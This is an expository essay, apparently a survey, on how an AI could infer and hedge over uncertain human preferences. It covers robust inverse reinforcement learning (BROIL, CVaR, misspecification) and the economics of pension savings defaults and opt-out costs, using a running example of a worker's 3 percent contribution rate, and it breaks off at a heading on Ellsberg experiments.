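| Action | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.95 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave the rate | 4.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
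| Raise it a little | 6.6 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Raise it a lot | 7.2 | 2.4 | 0 |

The first column is ordinary expected value and the last is maximin. In the middle column, the worst half of the small rise's outcomes consists of all of the preference explanation (probability 0.4, value 3) and part of the mistake explanation (probability 0.1, value 9). Their weighted average is 4.2, so the small rise is narrowly the best.

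CVaR is a special case of maxmin expected utility. It gives the lowest expected value that we can reach by multiplying the probability of any explanation by at most 1/(1 − α). At α = 0.5 we can at most double a probability, so q can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. This cap limits the influence of far-fetched explanations. At α = 0.95, an explanation with a one in ten million chance of being true gets a weight of at most one in 500,000, whereas under maximin it could determine the choice of action by itself. But somebody has to supply the initial probabilities.

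BROIL maximises a mixture of the mean and CVaR:

λ × E[X] + (1 − λ) × CVaR(X)

At λ = 1 the AI considers only the mean, and at λ = 0 only the bad outcomes. If α is 0.95, the worker's AI does not change the rate when λ is below 0.36, raises it a little when λ is between 0.36 and 0.83, and raises it a lot when λ is above 0.83.

To turn this into a linear program, Brown and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Call this list of frequencies u. The value of the policy under a reward function rᵢ is then a weighted sum, rᵢ · u. Further linear constraints make sure that the policy enters and leaves each situation at matching rates, so that u describes something the AI could really do. The shortfall in the CVaR formula is not linear, but we can replace it with a new variable zᵢ for each reward function, which has to be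 at least 0 and at least σ − rᵢ · u. If reward function i has probability pᵢ, the program maximises

λ Σ pᵢ (rᵢ · u) + (1 − λ) [σ − Σ pᵢ zᵢ / (1 − α)]

by choosing u, σ and the zᵢ together. Dividing the frequency of each action by the total for its situation turns u back into a policy. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of situations in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. Maximising the cut-off itself, known as value at risk, would be much harder, and it would ignore how bad the outcomes below the cut-off are.

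### Machines and red squares

Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on the problem of when a factory should replace machine parts. The AI had no demonstrations, only assumed distributions for the costs. Replacing parts was expensive, while doing nothing was cheap on average but occasionally very expensive, especially in the later of a machine's four life stages. The researchers sampled 2,000 reward functions and set α at 0.99.

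At λ = 1 the AI never replaced any parts. As λ fell, it began to replace them at random. At λ = 0 it replaced them at random in the second and third stages and always in the fourth. This randomness is a hedge, like the lottery between leaving the worker's rate alone and raising it slightly. By giving up a little expected value, the AI made the bad outcomes much better.

In the second experiment, the AI saw one demonstration on a grid of white and red squares. The demonstrator walked to the exit using only white squares, which suggested that red was worse but not how much worse. The demonstration did not cover the top right of the grid, where the shortest way out crossed red squares. The AI again planned for 2,000 reward functions, this time sampled from those that made the demonstration likely, and α was set to 0.95.

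An AI that maximised the mean took the shortcut through red. The most cautious setting, λ = 0, produced different policies depending on how Brown and colleagues measured performance. When they measured the policy's own value, the AI still took a shortcut through one red square on the far right, because white squares probably carried a penalty too and a long detour would cross many of them. When they measured its value relative to the demonstrator's, the AI avoided red completely. The demonstrator had stayed on white, so the AI risked doing much worse only if it stepped on red and red turned out to be terrible.

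The choice of measure also matters for the worker. We can compare each action's value, its margin over what she does now, and its regret, again with q = 0.4 and α = 0.95.

| What the AI measures | Leaves the rate | Raises it a little | Raises it a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the worker | λ below 0.36 | 0.36 to 0.83 | above 0.83 |
| Margin over her present rate | λ below 0.63 | 0.63 to 0.83 | above 0.83 |
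| Regret | never | λ below 0.83 | above 0.83 |

If we measure the margin, adding the same number to every value in a column no longer changes the result. But her present behaviour also becomes the only perfectly safe choice, which is hard to justify when the question is whether that behaviour is a mistake.

Brown and colleagues also ran two older methods on the grid. The maximin method of Syed, Bowling and Schapire always avoided red, but because it prioritised matching the demonstrator's use of each colour, it moved partly at random and was sometimes slow to leave. Maximum-entropy IRL, which fits a single reward function and keeps behaviour as random as the demonstration allows, sometimes crossed red squares and sometimes moved away from the exit. BROIL did better than both on average and in the worst cases.

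That comparison favoured BROIL. Brown and colleagues scored every policy on the same 2,000 reward functions that BROIL had used for planning, and no policy can beat BROIL on the mixture it maximises. The result shows how much worse the older methods do if those 2,000 functions and their probabilities are right, but it isn't evidence that they are right.

### Larger tasks

Javed and colleagues provide a better test. They extended BROIL to tasks with continuous movement and unknown physics by adjusting the policy in small steps towards a higher value of the same mixture. In one task, a simulated robot had to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border. It saw three pairs of human demonstrations and learned which one in each pair was better. The last column of the table below shows how many steps of a 100-step run each robot spent in the border.

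| Method | Rubbish collected | Steps in the grey border |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copy the better demonstrations | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Plan for the likeliest reward function | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Plan for the average reward function | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Extended BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 |

The demonstrations left it unclear whether the person liked rubbish collection or just liked the white area in the middle. The most likely reward function gave some credit for being in the white area, so the robot that followed it tended to stay there. The hedging robot also had to do well under reward functions that penalised the white area, which meant collecting rubbish.

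In another task, a robot arm had to reach a target, and sometimes a region that no demonstration had entered was in the way. The arm that planned for the average reward function spent 13.5 steps per run in the region, while the hedging arm spent 1.7 steps there and slightly more time at the target. In the Atari game *Boxing*, the hedging player won by an average of 23.9 hits, compared with 1.7 for the best of the other methods.

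Hedging worked well in these tasks because some policy was good under nearly all the plausible reward functions. Collecting rubbish without touching the border is close to a dominant action, like moving the worker's savings to a cheaper fund, but no such action exists for her contribution rate. Javed and colleagues also reported the best λ they found for each task, which was 0.8 for rubbish and 0.3 for boxing. A developer who did not know the true reward function could not have picked these values by checking the results. Putting nearly all the weight on bad outcomes could also make training unstable. In a navigation task, the policy for λ = 0 did worse than the one for λ = 0.2, both on average and in its bad outcomes.

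### Looking for a neutral average

BROIL needs probabilities for the reward functions, and a developer with no information about a person might want probabilities that don't favour any reward function. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli try to find such probabilities. They consider how to extend an expert's known behaviour in one environment to another, and sort existing methods into three groups. Best-case methods pick any reward function from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. Worst-case methods minimise the largest regret across the set. Average-case methods minimise the average regret, which is equivalent to maximising expected value.

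The worst-case rule fails unless someone limits the size of the rewards. If a reward function fits the expert's behaviour, the same function multiplied by a thousand, or by any larger number, usually fits too. So if a policy has any regret under some feasible function, its largest regret is infinite. Lazzati and Metelli give an example where this happens to every policy, so the rule gives no basis for choosing among them. The usual remedy is to keep every reward between −1 and 1, but they point out that nobody knows what bias this limit introduces. The free unit in the worker's table causes the same problem, with two columns instead of thousands.

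The obvious neutral prior is uniform, making every reward function within those limits equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this prior favours some behaviours over others before the AI has observed anything. In their example, a person in the first of two rooms can stay or move to the second, where they can stay in either of two ways but can't leave. If the person cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present, their best choice depends on which of the three ways of staying has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be the best, and two of them are in the second room. So the uniform prior implies a two-thirds chance that the person wants to move, even though moving and staying each account for two of the four possible policies.

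Lazzati and Metelli correct this by limiting the values that a reward function implies, rather than the rewards themselves, which gives every policy they consider the same total weight. However, a prior that is neutral in one environment may not be neutral in another. Equal totals also matter less once the AI knows the expert's whole policy, because it then needs only the relative weights of the reward functions that fit that policy, and these don't depend on the total.

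To minimise average regret, the AI can simply plan for the average of the feasible reward functions. With the new prior, this average has a very simple form. For an expert who always acts optimally, it is

- 1 for the action the expert took in each situation they reached,
- 0 for every other action in those situations.

In situations the expert never reached, all actions get the same reward. For two common models of a noisy expert, the average depends on the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking each action.

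On the situations the expert reached, the first reward function is the same as D from Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanation, in which a person wants to do exactly what she does. For one of the noisy models, the second is the function that Rawat and Rust said could fit any behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli derive these functions by averaging and do not claim that the expert really has such goals, but the AI still acts on them. It tries to repeat the expert's actions, so the worker's AI would keep her at 3 percent.

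In their simulations, an expert moved around a 10-by-10 grid. The AI then had to act in a grid where each arrow action moved it in the opposite direction, and some squares were sometimes forbidden. The AI's policy closely resembled that of a mimic designed to reproduce how often the expert took each action in each square. The main difference was that the AI treated all the squares the expert had visited as equally important, while the mimic gave more weight to those the expert visited often.

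Lazzati and Metelli gave the AI full knowledge of the expert's policy wherever the expert went. They did not compare the policies with a hidden true goal, so they did not test whether the expert would have been pleased. In the reversed grid, an expert who had pressed "right" to reach a square on the right would want to press "left", so repeating the old action would take the AI away from the goal. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier researchers had found that the logarithmic reward could cause errors in new environments, and had added further assumptions to avoid them.

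### Several imperfect demonstrators

More demonstrators can help if they make different mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask the developer to declare how far each demonstrator might fall short of the best policy. If demonstrator k has a declared limit of εₖ, the AI keeps only the reward functions R for which

regret(demonstrator k, R) ≤ εₖ

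and does this for all the demonstrators at once. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set. The AI does not need to know why a demonstrator falls short, so the same limit covers forgetfulness, inertia or lack of skill.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. In one version, each demonstrator knew about a different shortcut and ignored the other 19. The AI learned a reward function from the demonstrations. Kim and colleagues then used that function to score the truly best policy and the policy it ranked highest, and measured the gap between the two scores. The gap was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with all 20. With maximum-entropy IRL it barely shrank, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method tends to reward whatever people do most often, and at any given shortcut 19 of the 20 demonstrators went the long way round.

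When the demonstrators instead became steadily more skilled, until the last one knew every shortcut, the gap fell from 0.428 to 0.002. With maximum-entropy IRL, it fell from 0.594 to 0.330.

They then trained a small language model to judge answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five software tools. Each of the five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. A good judge should prefer a perfect answer to one with a single error. The trained model did so 63.7 percent of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2 percent with five. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32.3 percent, which is worse than random guessing.

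This is a strong result for mistakes that differ from person to person, but it would help less with a workforce in which everyone stays at the default rate out of inertia, since a thousand such workers all show the AI the same thing. Once Kim and colleagues have their set of reward functions, they pick the one that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy they assume is worse, rather than hedging. When nobody knows the right limits, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance, but a developer can check performance only in tasks where the right answer is known.

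### When the model of the person is wrong

Like most IRL methods, BROIL and the averaging method assume in advance how a person plans, usually that she is rational apart from random slips. *Human irrationality* (2021) illustrates the danger with someone who looks only a few steps ahead. She walks to a reward at the bottom of a grid because she cannot see the one at the top. An AI that assumes she is nearly rational concludes that the bottom reward is almost as good as the top one, or better. In simulations on random decision problems and a driving task, the AI's inferences were far less accurate when it assumed the wrong kind of irrationality than when it knew the right kind.

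Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. They prove that under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function, arbitrarily small errors in the predicted behaviour can put the inferred reward function at a distance close to 1 from the true one.

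Someone who very slightly prefers tea to coffee behaves almost exactly like someone who very slightly prefers coffee, so a tiny error can reverse the inferred preference. The mistake may not matter much, because the person hardly cares which drink they get.

Skalse and Abate's result about patience is more worrying. They prove that an error about how patient a person is, however small, can leave an AI badly wrong about what she values. Suppose she values a reward at 94 percent as much for each step she has to wait, but the AI assumes 95 percent. Adding a bonus on arrival in a situation and subtracting it on departure leaves her behaviour unchanged if the two cancel at 94 percent, so the AI infers the same reward function with or without the bonus. But at 95 percent the two no longer cancel, and if the bonus is 1,000 points, the AI's calculation for that situation is off by 10 points per visit.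 The bonus can be as large as we like, so the AI must be badly wrong about at least one of the people who would behave this way. Small errors about how actions affect the world can have the same effect.

In the standard model of noisy choice, an AI that knows a person's policy exactly can get the reliability parameter β wrong and still rank all her options correctly, because the error only rescales the whole reward function. When the AI has only a few demonstrations, β matters because it determines how readily the AI explains an action as a slip. In the experiment with red squares, Brown and colleagues set β at 10, and the most cautious policy based on its own value departed from the demonstration in one square. With a much higher β, it copied every action.

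Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too prove that a small error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. But their proof uses a person whose bias appears at exactly the actions the AI happened to record, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Under an extra condition on how behaviour responds to the reward function, they prove that

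expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. The error in the model is the average difference between how the person behaves and how the model predicts she would behave given her true reward function. Roughly, the condition rules out cases where making an option more rewarding first makes a person less likely to choose a rival option and later makes her more likely to choose it.

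Hong and colleagues' experiments fit this bound. In three small grids, simulated people were short-sighted or underestimated how often they would slip, and the errors in the inferred reward grew gradually with the bias. The researchers then recorded ten real people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers made the AI's model of the players more realistic, its estimate of where the players were trying to land became steadily more accurate.

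In each of these tasks, the AI had to learn only one number, the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad, so it had much less room to confuse preferences with mistakes than it would with a person's finances. Hong and colleagues also assume that the correct model would identify a unique reward function. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases, and that the squared error between two reward functions can be tiny even when they rank all policies in opposite orders. The experiments are still good evidence that better models help when the task is simple and there are few possible goals.

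The bound is hard to apply to the worker because the AI can't calculate the model's error without knowing what she wants. If she wants to save more, the error is very large, because a rational planner with her true reward function would raise the rate, while she keeps it at 3 percent.

### Hedging over planners as well

Suppose an AI applies BROIL to the payroll record and assumes that the worker is rational. All 2,000 of its sampled reward functions would then rank 3 percent first. Leaving the rate alone dominates both rises, so the AI does that for any λ and any α. Changing these parameters can make the AI more cautious about her preferences, but it can't make the AI consider that she might be making a mistake.

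A developer could widen the sample by having the AI draw a planner first and then a reward function that explains her behaviour under that planner. Brown and colleagues note that BROIL works with any distribution over reward functions. In the simplest version, the sample contains only the two columns of the table. With λ at 0.5 and α at 0.95, the AI makes the small rise if the rational planner's probability is between 0.05 and 0.5, and leaves the rate alone if the probability is higher. The payroll record cannot change that probability. Scale also becomes a problem again, because each planner has its own β. A wrong β is harmless when the AI uses one planner, but here it would multiply only one of the columns.

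The limits that Kim and colleagues use let an AI include many planners without giving each a probability. If the worker wants to save more, she loses 8 points by staying at 3 percent. An AI told that her behaviour loses her at most 8 points would therefore keep both columns. If it then used minimax regret, it would make the small rise. With a limit of 7, it would keep only the preference column and leave the rate alone.

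## Savings defaults and the economics of possible mistakes

An employer that automatically enrols its staff in a pension has to pick a starting contribution rate without knowing why people stick to it. Economists have studied this problem with payroll data, mostly from American 401(k) plans, which are pensions that employers run and often pay into. The data show large *default effects*, meaning that people are more likely to end up with an option if it is the one they get by doing nothing. Whether these effects leave people better off can't be read from the data.

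### Is the cost of opting out real?

In Goldin and Reck's model, a worker behaves as if switching away from the default had a cost, γ. She would really bear only a share s of this as-if cost, where s is between 0 and 1. If u is her valuation of the rates and d is the default, her welfare is

u(d) if she stays, and u(x) − sγ if she switches to x.

Payroll data cannot reveal s, because its value depends on why she stays.

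| Why she stays | Real share of the as-if cost |
|---|---:|
| Switching takes real effort | 1 |
| She overestimates the effort | between 0 and 1 |
| She gives later benefits 70 percent of their proper weight | 0.7 |
| She has a bias towards the status quo | 0 |
| She never thinks about it | 0 |

In the third row, $70 of real effort is enough to put her off a change worth $100 to her.

The model has some support. It predicts that fewer people will choose a given rate when the default is close to it, because people who would otherwise have picked that rate settle for the default. Researchers have found this pattern in pension contributions, charitable gifts, taxi tips and office thermostats. If defaults worked mainly by pulling everyone's choice towards them, we would expect more people to choose rates close to the default.

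The best policy depends on s. Suppose a firm has 100 workers, a default of 6 percent and an as-if cost of $1,000 for each worker. Sixty workers like 6 percent best. The other 40 would each gain $500 from a different rate, which isn't enough to make them switch, so the default leaves the workforce $20,000 short of the ideal. If the firm makes everyone write down a rate, all 100 get the rate they want, but together they bear a real cost of $100,000 × s. Making them choose is therefore better only if s is below 0.2.

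Goldin and Reck prove a general version of this. If an employer can make everyone choose, doing so is the best policy when s is low enough and the worst when s is high enough. It is the worst because, when the cost is real, people who keep a default are right to keep it. An employer can make people choose by requiring a decision when they are hired, or by setting a *penalty default* so unattractive that everyone opts out. Their example is a law that would take the whole estate of anyone who died without a will.

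They then estimated the model for one firm, which added 50 cents to each dollar employees saved, up to 6 percent of pay. For an employee on the median salary of $40,000, the average as-if cost was $2,028. About 40 percent of employees had no as-if cost, while a tenth behaved as if switching would cost them more than $6,000.

In a 2017 draft of their 2022 journal article, Goldin and Reck found that making employees choose was best if less than 6 to 9 percent of the as-if cost, about $120 to $180, was real. A February 2020 manuscript gives a threshold of 8 percent, about $160. Above the threshold, the best policy was the default that the fewest employees would opt out of. At this firm, that default was to contribute 6 percent of pay, the rate at which employees received the full employer contribution.

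Reasonable people could disagree about whether the real cost is above or below $160. Filling in a form surely costs most people less than that, but working out how much to save for retirement might cost more. In the 2017 draft, Goldin and Reck thought the real cost was probably low enough to favour making people choose. They added that uncertainty about the cost counts against making people choose, because the results of doing so depend much more on s.

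A small chance that the whole cost is real can change the policy. Welfare in the model falls linearly as s rises, so a planner who maximises expected value needs only the average of s. If the planner sees a 90 percent chance that none of the cost is real and a 10 percent chance that all of it is, the average is 10 percent, which is above the 8 percent threshold. The planner should therefore minimise opt-outs, despite being fairly confident that inertia is a mistake.

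The estimate of γ is uncertain too. Goldin and Reck cite two studies, by Abaluck and Adams and by Heiss and colleagues, in which as-if switching costs fell from thousands of dollars to hundreds once the researchers allowed for inattention. Choukhmane's figure for pensions was about $250. A different model of why people stay would therefore need its own threshold, and the 8 percent and $160 figures may not apply to it.

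### Minimising opt-outs

If the employer cannot make people choose, the disagreement mostly disappears. Goldin and Reck find that 6 percent is then the best default for this firm, whatever the value of s. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) had already found that the best default barely differed across several explanations of inertia.

Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov also examined Thaler and Sunstein's 2003 rule of thumb of choosing the default that the fewest people leave. They concluded from simulations that the rule "yields small welfare losses even when it is suboptimal" (quoted in Bernheim and Mueller Gastell, *Optimal Default Options*, 2020). This is reassuring for an employer who has to set some default.

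This is less reassuring if making people choose is also an option. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov considered charging people who keep the default, and pointed out that this could badly hurt anyone who stays passive regardless. Goldin and Reck reply that removing the default avoids this problem. They also note that the 2015 calculations assumed roughly the equivalent of a real share of 1 percent. By Goldin and Reck's estimates, a share that low would favour making people choose.

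Bernheim and Mueller Gastell explain when the rule of thumb works. If opt-out costs are small, the people who keep a default have favourite rates spread fairly evenly on either side of it. Each person's loss from staying grows with the square of the distance between the default and their favourite rate. Those furthest away lose almost γ, since anyone who would lose more switches. With an even spread, the average squared distance is a third of the largest, so people who stay lose γ/3 on average and avoid a real cost of sγ. Minimising opt-outs is therefore approximately best if s is above one-third, and maximising them is approximately best if s is below it.

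One-third is far above Goldin and Reck's 8 percent, and the employer's contribution probably explains much of the gap. Many employees want to save exactly 6 percent, because the employer adds nothing for savings above that rate. A 6 percent default gives them that rate without any effort. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell show that when many people want the same rate and opting out takes little effort, the best default is one that many people keep, however biased they are.

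These results apply when the effort is in carrying out a decision, such as finding and filling in the form. If the hard part is working out what one wants, pressure to choose may only lead people to choose without working it out, as when a worker writes down the first number she thinks of.

Making people choose is also less attractive if they choose badly. Goldin and Reck extend their model to workers who save too little even when they pick a rate themselves. Forced choice is then best only if people greatly exaggerate the burden of switching and their mistakes about how much to save are modest. Raising the default doesn't always increase saving, because some workers who would have accepted a moderate rate may opt out and choose a low one.

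*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) reaches a related result about policies that restrict people's options or influence their choices. The best policy depends, for each preference, on the share of people who have it multiplied by how often they choose badly. The calculation about the worker's veto had the same form. Evidence that many people make mistakes therefore doesn't justify a policy without some idea of what those people want.

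### Using choices from different frames

Bernheim and Rangel (2009) try to avoid deciding which choices are mistakes. They compare a person's choices across different *frames*, which are ways of presenting a choice that don't affect what is good for the person. They rank one option above another only if the person's choices in every frame agree.

Suppose the worker keeps whichever rate is the default, 3 percent or 8 percent. The criterion then cannot rank the two rates. It can still rank a cheap fund above an otherwise identical expensive one if she would choose the cheap one under either default. This is the same idea as dominance in the decision table, with frames in place of explanations. Like dominance, it usually gives no answer, because most interesting policies help people according to their choices in one frame and hurt them according to their choices in another.

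Choices that agree across frames can also mislead. Masatlioglu and colleagues (2012) showed that someone might choose the same option in every frame because she never notices an alternative she would prefer. If the worker looks only at the first fund on the list, and the expensive fund always comes first, she will choose it in every frame and the criterion will recommend the wrong fund.

Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, extend the approach to cases where the frames disagree. They assume that there is something the person ought to choose, that her choices within any one frame are consistent, and that in at least one frame she chooses what she ought to. The planner does not know which frame that is.

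The paper's first result is that a planner who respects agreement between frames must rank options using only the person's utility in each frame. Suppose the planner prefers pension plan A to plan B, although the two tie in every frame. If the planner's preferences have no sudden jumps, a small enough bonus can be added to plan B without changing the planner's preference for A. But the person now prefers B in every frame, so the planner is no longer respecting agreement between frames.

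This does not tell the planner how to trade one frame off against another. With assumptions like those of ordinary expected utility, the planner values an option x by a weighted sum over the frames,

w(x) = Σ ψ(θ) u(x, θ)

where u(x, θ) is the person's utility in frame θ and ψ(θ) is the weight on that frame. The weight can be the probability that the frame is the right guide, or a judgement about how much the frame should count. If the planner has only a set of plausible weights, and accepts Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, the rule becomes maxmin expected utility, which scores each option by its lowest weighted sum across the set.

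Both rules need utilities that are comparable across frames, which is the same difficulty as comparing the table's columns.

In many applications there are only two frames, which differ over something that may be a bias or may be an unusual preference. Naik and Reck write V for the difference it makes to utility, and the weighted sum becomes

w = u + ψV

Here u is utility without the disputed part, V, and ψ is the weight on treating V as a real preference. At ψ = 0 the planner treats V as a bias, and at ψ = 1 the planner respects it fully. The paper applies the formula to people who dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and to lottery players who give the jackpot more weight than its probability justifies.

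For defaults, V is −γ if the person switches and 0 if she stays, so ψ plays the same role as s. In the worker's decision table, u is the mistake column and V is the preference column minus the mistake column. V is 2 for leaving the rate unchanged, −6 for the small rise and −12 for the large rise. The formula gives the same expected values as before, with ψ in place of q.

### Which defaults are robust

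If the planner knows which rate a worker would pick without opt-out costs, that rate is the best default whatever the value of ψ, because the worker never has to switch.

Usually the planner doesn't know ψ. Naik and Reck analyse a case where workers' favourite rates follow a bell curve and each worker's loss grows with the square of the gap between their actual rate and their favourite. The best default is then either the average favourite rate, which minimises opt-outs, or the most extreme rate available, which makes nearly everyone choose. Which of the two is better depends on ψ.

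A planner who uses the worst-case rule judges each default by the highest plausible value of ψ, because the cost of switching reduces welfare only if it is real. The planner therefore chooses the extreme default only if the whole plausible range of ψ lies below the threshold, and otherwise chooses a moderate one. On Goldin and Reck's estimates for the firm with the matching contribution, a planner who thought that between 0 and 5 percent of the cost was real would use the extreme default to make employees choose, while one who thought the range was 0 to 10 percent would set the default at 6 percent.

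The two rules can disagree. In the firm with 100 workers, suppose the planner's best guess of ψ is 0.15 but anything from 0.05 to 0.25 is plausible. At 0.15, making everyone choose has a real cost of $15,000, less than the $20,000 loss from the default, so a planner using the weighted sum makes them choose. At 0.25 the real cost is $25,000, so a planner using the worst-case rule keeps the default.

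A planner with precise weights may also prefer the moderate default, out of a dislike of policies whose value depends heavily on which frame is right. With two frames, the variance in a person's welfare is

ψ(1 − ψ)V²

This variance is zero for someone who keeps the default and, for a given ψ, largest for someone with a high as-if cost who has to switch. Naik and Reck call the dislike of this variance "paternalistic risk aversion".

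As with maximin in the decision table, the worst-case result depends on where we put the zero in each frame. Naik and Reck set it by assuming that a worker who keeps the default is equally well off in both. Suppose every ψ from 0 to 1 is plausible, and we subtract $1,000 per worker from every outcome in the frame where the cost isn't real. The lowest value is then −$1,200 per worker for keeping the default and −$1,000 for making everyone choose, so the worst-case rule now favours making everyone choose. There is a good reason for the original zero, since whether the cost is real makes no difference to someone who never has to switch. The worker's decision table has no similarly natural place to put the zero.

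The weighted sum gives a clearer answer when the problem is impatience. Suppose that in every month of her life, the worker wants to spend more that month and save in later ones. We can treat each month as a frame. Naik and Reck show that if all these frames have equal weight, the planner should rank her options as a patient person would, even if her impatience is a real preference. She gives every month extra weight when it is the present, so the extra weights balance out. This result assumes that her impatience stays equally strong throughout her life and that she still cares about how well off she was in the past. If she is impatient only when young, the planner has to decide how much her younger self should count.

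Naik dates the latest version of the work to October 2025. Its abstract still includes both the worst-case rule and paternalistic risk aversion, and now lists nudging among the applications.

### Learning the weights from other people

People without the suspected bias might show what the others would choose if they didn't have it. In their work on framing effects, Goldin and Reck use people who make the same choice in every frame.

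Suppose every worker at a firm wants to save either 3 or 8 percent, and the firm starts new staff at one of these rates at random. Of those who start at 3 percent, 30 percent move up to 8. Of those who start at 8 percent, 20 percent move down to 3. If nobody rejects a rate merely because it is the default, 20 percent of workers choose 3 percent either way, 30 percent choose 8 percent either way, and the other 50 percent follow the default. Among workers who choose the same rate either way, 40 percent want 3 percent. If those who follow the default have the same mix of preferences, 40 percent of them want 3 percent too.

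This would give the AI an estimate of q for its worker. Out of 100 people who start at 3 percent, 70 stay. Of those 70, 20 are consistent choosers who want 3 percent, and 20 of the 50 followers also want it, so q is 40/70, or 0.57. This is higher than 0.4 because staying at 3 percent is itself evidence of wanting it. With q at 0.57, the small rise has the highest expected value. Without the assumption about followers, q could be anywhere from 0.29, if they all want 8 percent, to 1, if they all want 3. Each of the three actions in the decision table is best somewhere in that range.

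Other researchers identify unbiased people by what they know or how they describe themselves. To estimate how much people would drink without bias, Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019) looked at consumers of sugary drinks who knew a lot about the health risks and reported no trouble with self-control. Naik and Reck set out what this method assumes:

- the experts' choices show what is good for them, and do not depend on the frame,
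- the researcher can observe those choices in at least one frame,
- other people would want the same things as the experts if they chose without bias.

The last assumption is often the hardest to defend. Someone who cares unusually about health may read up on sugar and have fewer sugary drinks, but this doesn't show that better information would make everyone else drink as few. Similarly, people who know a lot about pensions may have higher incomes and less need for cash, so an AI that took them as a model for the worker would be too quick to conclude that she ought to save more. Goldin and Reck's pension estimates have a related weakness, because they use the choices of employees who opted out to infer what passive employees want, which assumes that opt-out costs and preferences for saving are unrelated.

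Naik and Reck suggest matching the decision rule to the kind of doubt. If the researcher has only a noisy measure of the experts' choices, ordinary probabilities are enough. If the experts may be slightly biased or unusual, a planner could consider a narrow range of weights around the estimate. A much wider range makes sense if the supposed bias might be a preference, since more data on experts would not settle which it is. These are only suggestions, but they give a developer a better basis for choosing a range than whether it looks cautious.

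Researchers can also ask people directly. Allcott and Kessler (2019) measured how much people would pay to receive a nudge, which helps if people can predict how they would behave with and without it. Another method works backwards from existing policies to the weights that would justify them. An employer with a penalty default, for example, seems to put almost no weight on opt-out costs. But those weights reflect the employer's beliefs, which may be no better founded than the AI's.

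### When there is no settled preference

All these methods look for something the person already wants. Many psychologists think people often construct their preferences when they choose, in which case there may be no existing preference to find. Naik and Reck reply that this objection applies less to their approach than to methods that claim to know the true preference, because the planner may treat the right frame as unknowable and use a range of weights.

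I think this is only a partial answer. A range of weights makes sense if one of the frames is right and nobody can tell which. If no frame is right, their central assumption is false, and there is no particular reason to follow a weighted average of the frames. The same problem arises if the person has a settled preference but every frame distorts it. If the worker would save too little both when she keeps the default and when she fills in a form, there may be no weighting of those two choices that gives the rate she wants. This objection applies less to Bernheim and Rangel, who were reluctant to assume true preferences at all, but their criterion still can't choose between 3 and 8 percent.

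Giving people a chance to reconsider might help separate slips from preferences. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, showed them where their choices conflicted with standard axioms of rational choice, and let them revise. The revised choices were more consistent with almost all the axioms, which suggests that some of the original choices were mistakes. But students who learn that their answers conflict might also make up a consistent preference on the spot, and their choices would become more consistent in either case.

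Economists face a related dilemma when they want to call some choices mistaken without imposing their own values or giving up the idea that choices are a guide to well-being. They often respond by judging people's choices against those people's own "true" preferences. *Banishing the Inner Econ and Justifying Paternalistic Nudges* rejects this approach and defends a different justification for paternalistic policies.

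The objection is a bigger problem for making people choose than for setting a moderate default. In Goldin and Reck's model, people who are made to choose benefit by getting the rate they already wanted. If the worker has never wanted any particular rate, she still has to make the effort of choosing, but the rate she gets may be one she made up while filling in the form.

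## Whether aversion to ambiguity is reasonable

Many people prefer a bet with known odds to a similar bet with unknown odds. Economists call this *ambiguity aversion*, and maxmin expected utility was partly an attempt to explain it. That rule judges an action by its lowest expected value over a range of probabilities. If the preference is reasonable, it lends some support to giving an AI a cautious rule. If it is a mistake, a developer who appeals to it would be copying a human bias into the AI.

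### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg published the standard example in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A player bets on the colour of one ball drawn from the urn.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Red | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Black | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |
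| Black or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

Ellsberg thought a reasonable person might prefer betting on red to betting on black, since there may be no black balls. The same person might prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow", since exactly 60 balls would win the first bet and as few as 30 might win the second.

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that P(red) > P(black). The second implies that

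P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

and taking P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(black) > P(red). The choices also violate Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which says that an outcome two options share should not affect the choice between them. Red and black both pay nothing on yellow, and the other two bets both pay 10 on yellow, so yellow should make no difference. The last column of the table shows that maxmin expected utility allows both choices.

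### What the experiments found

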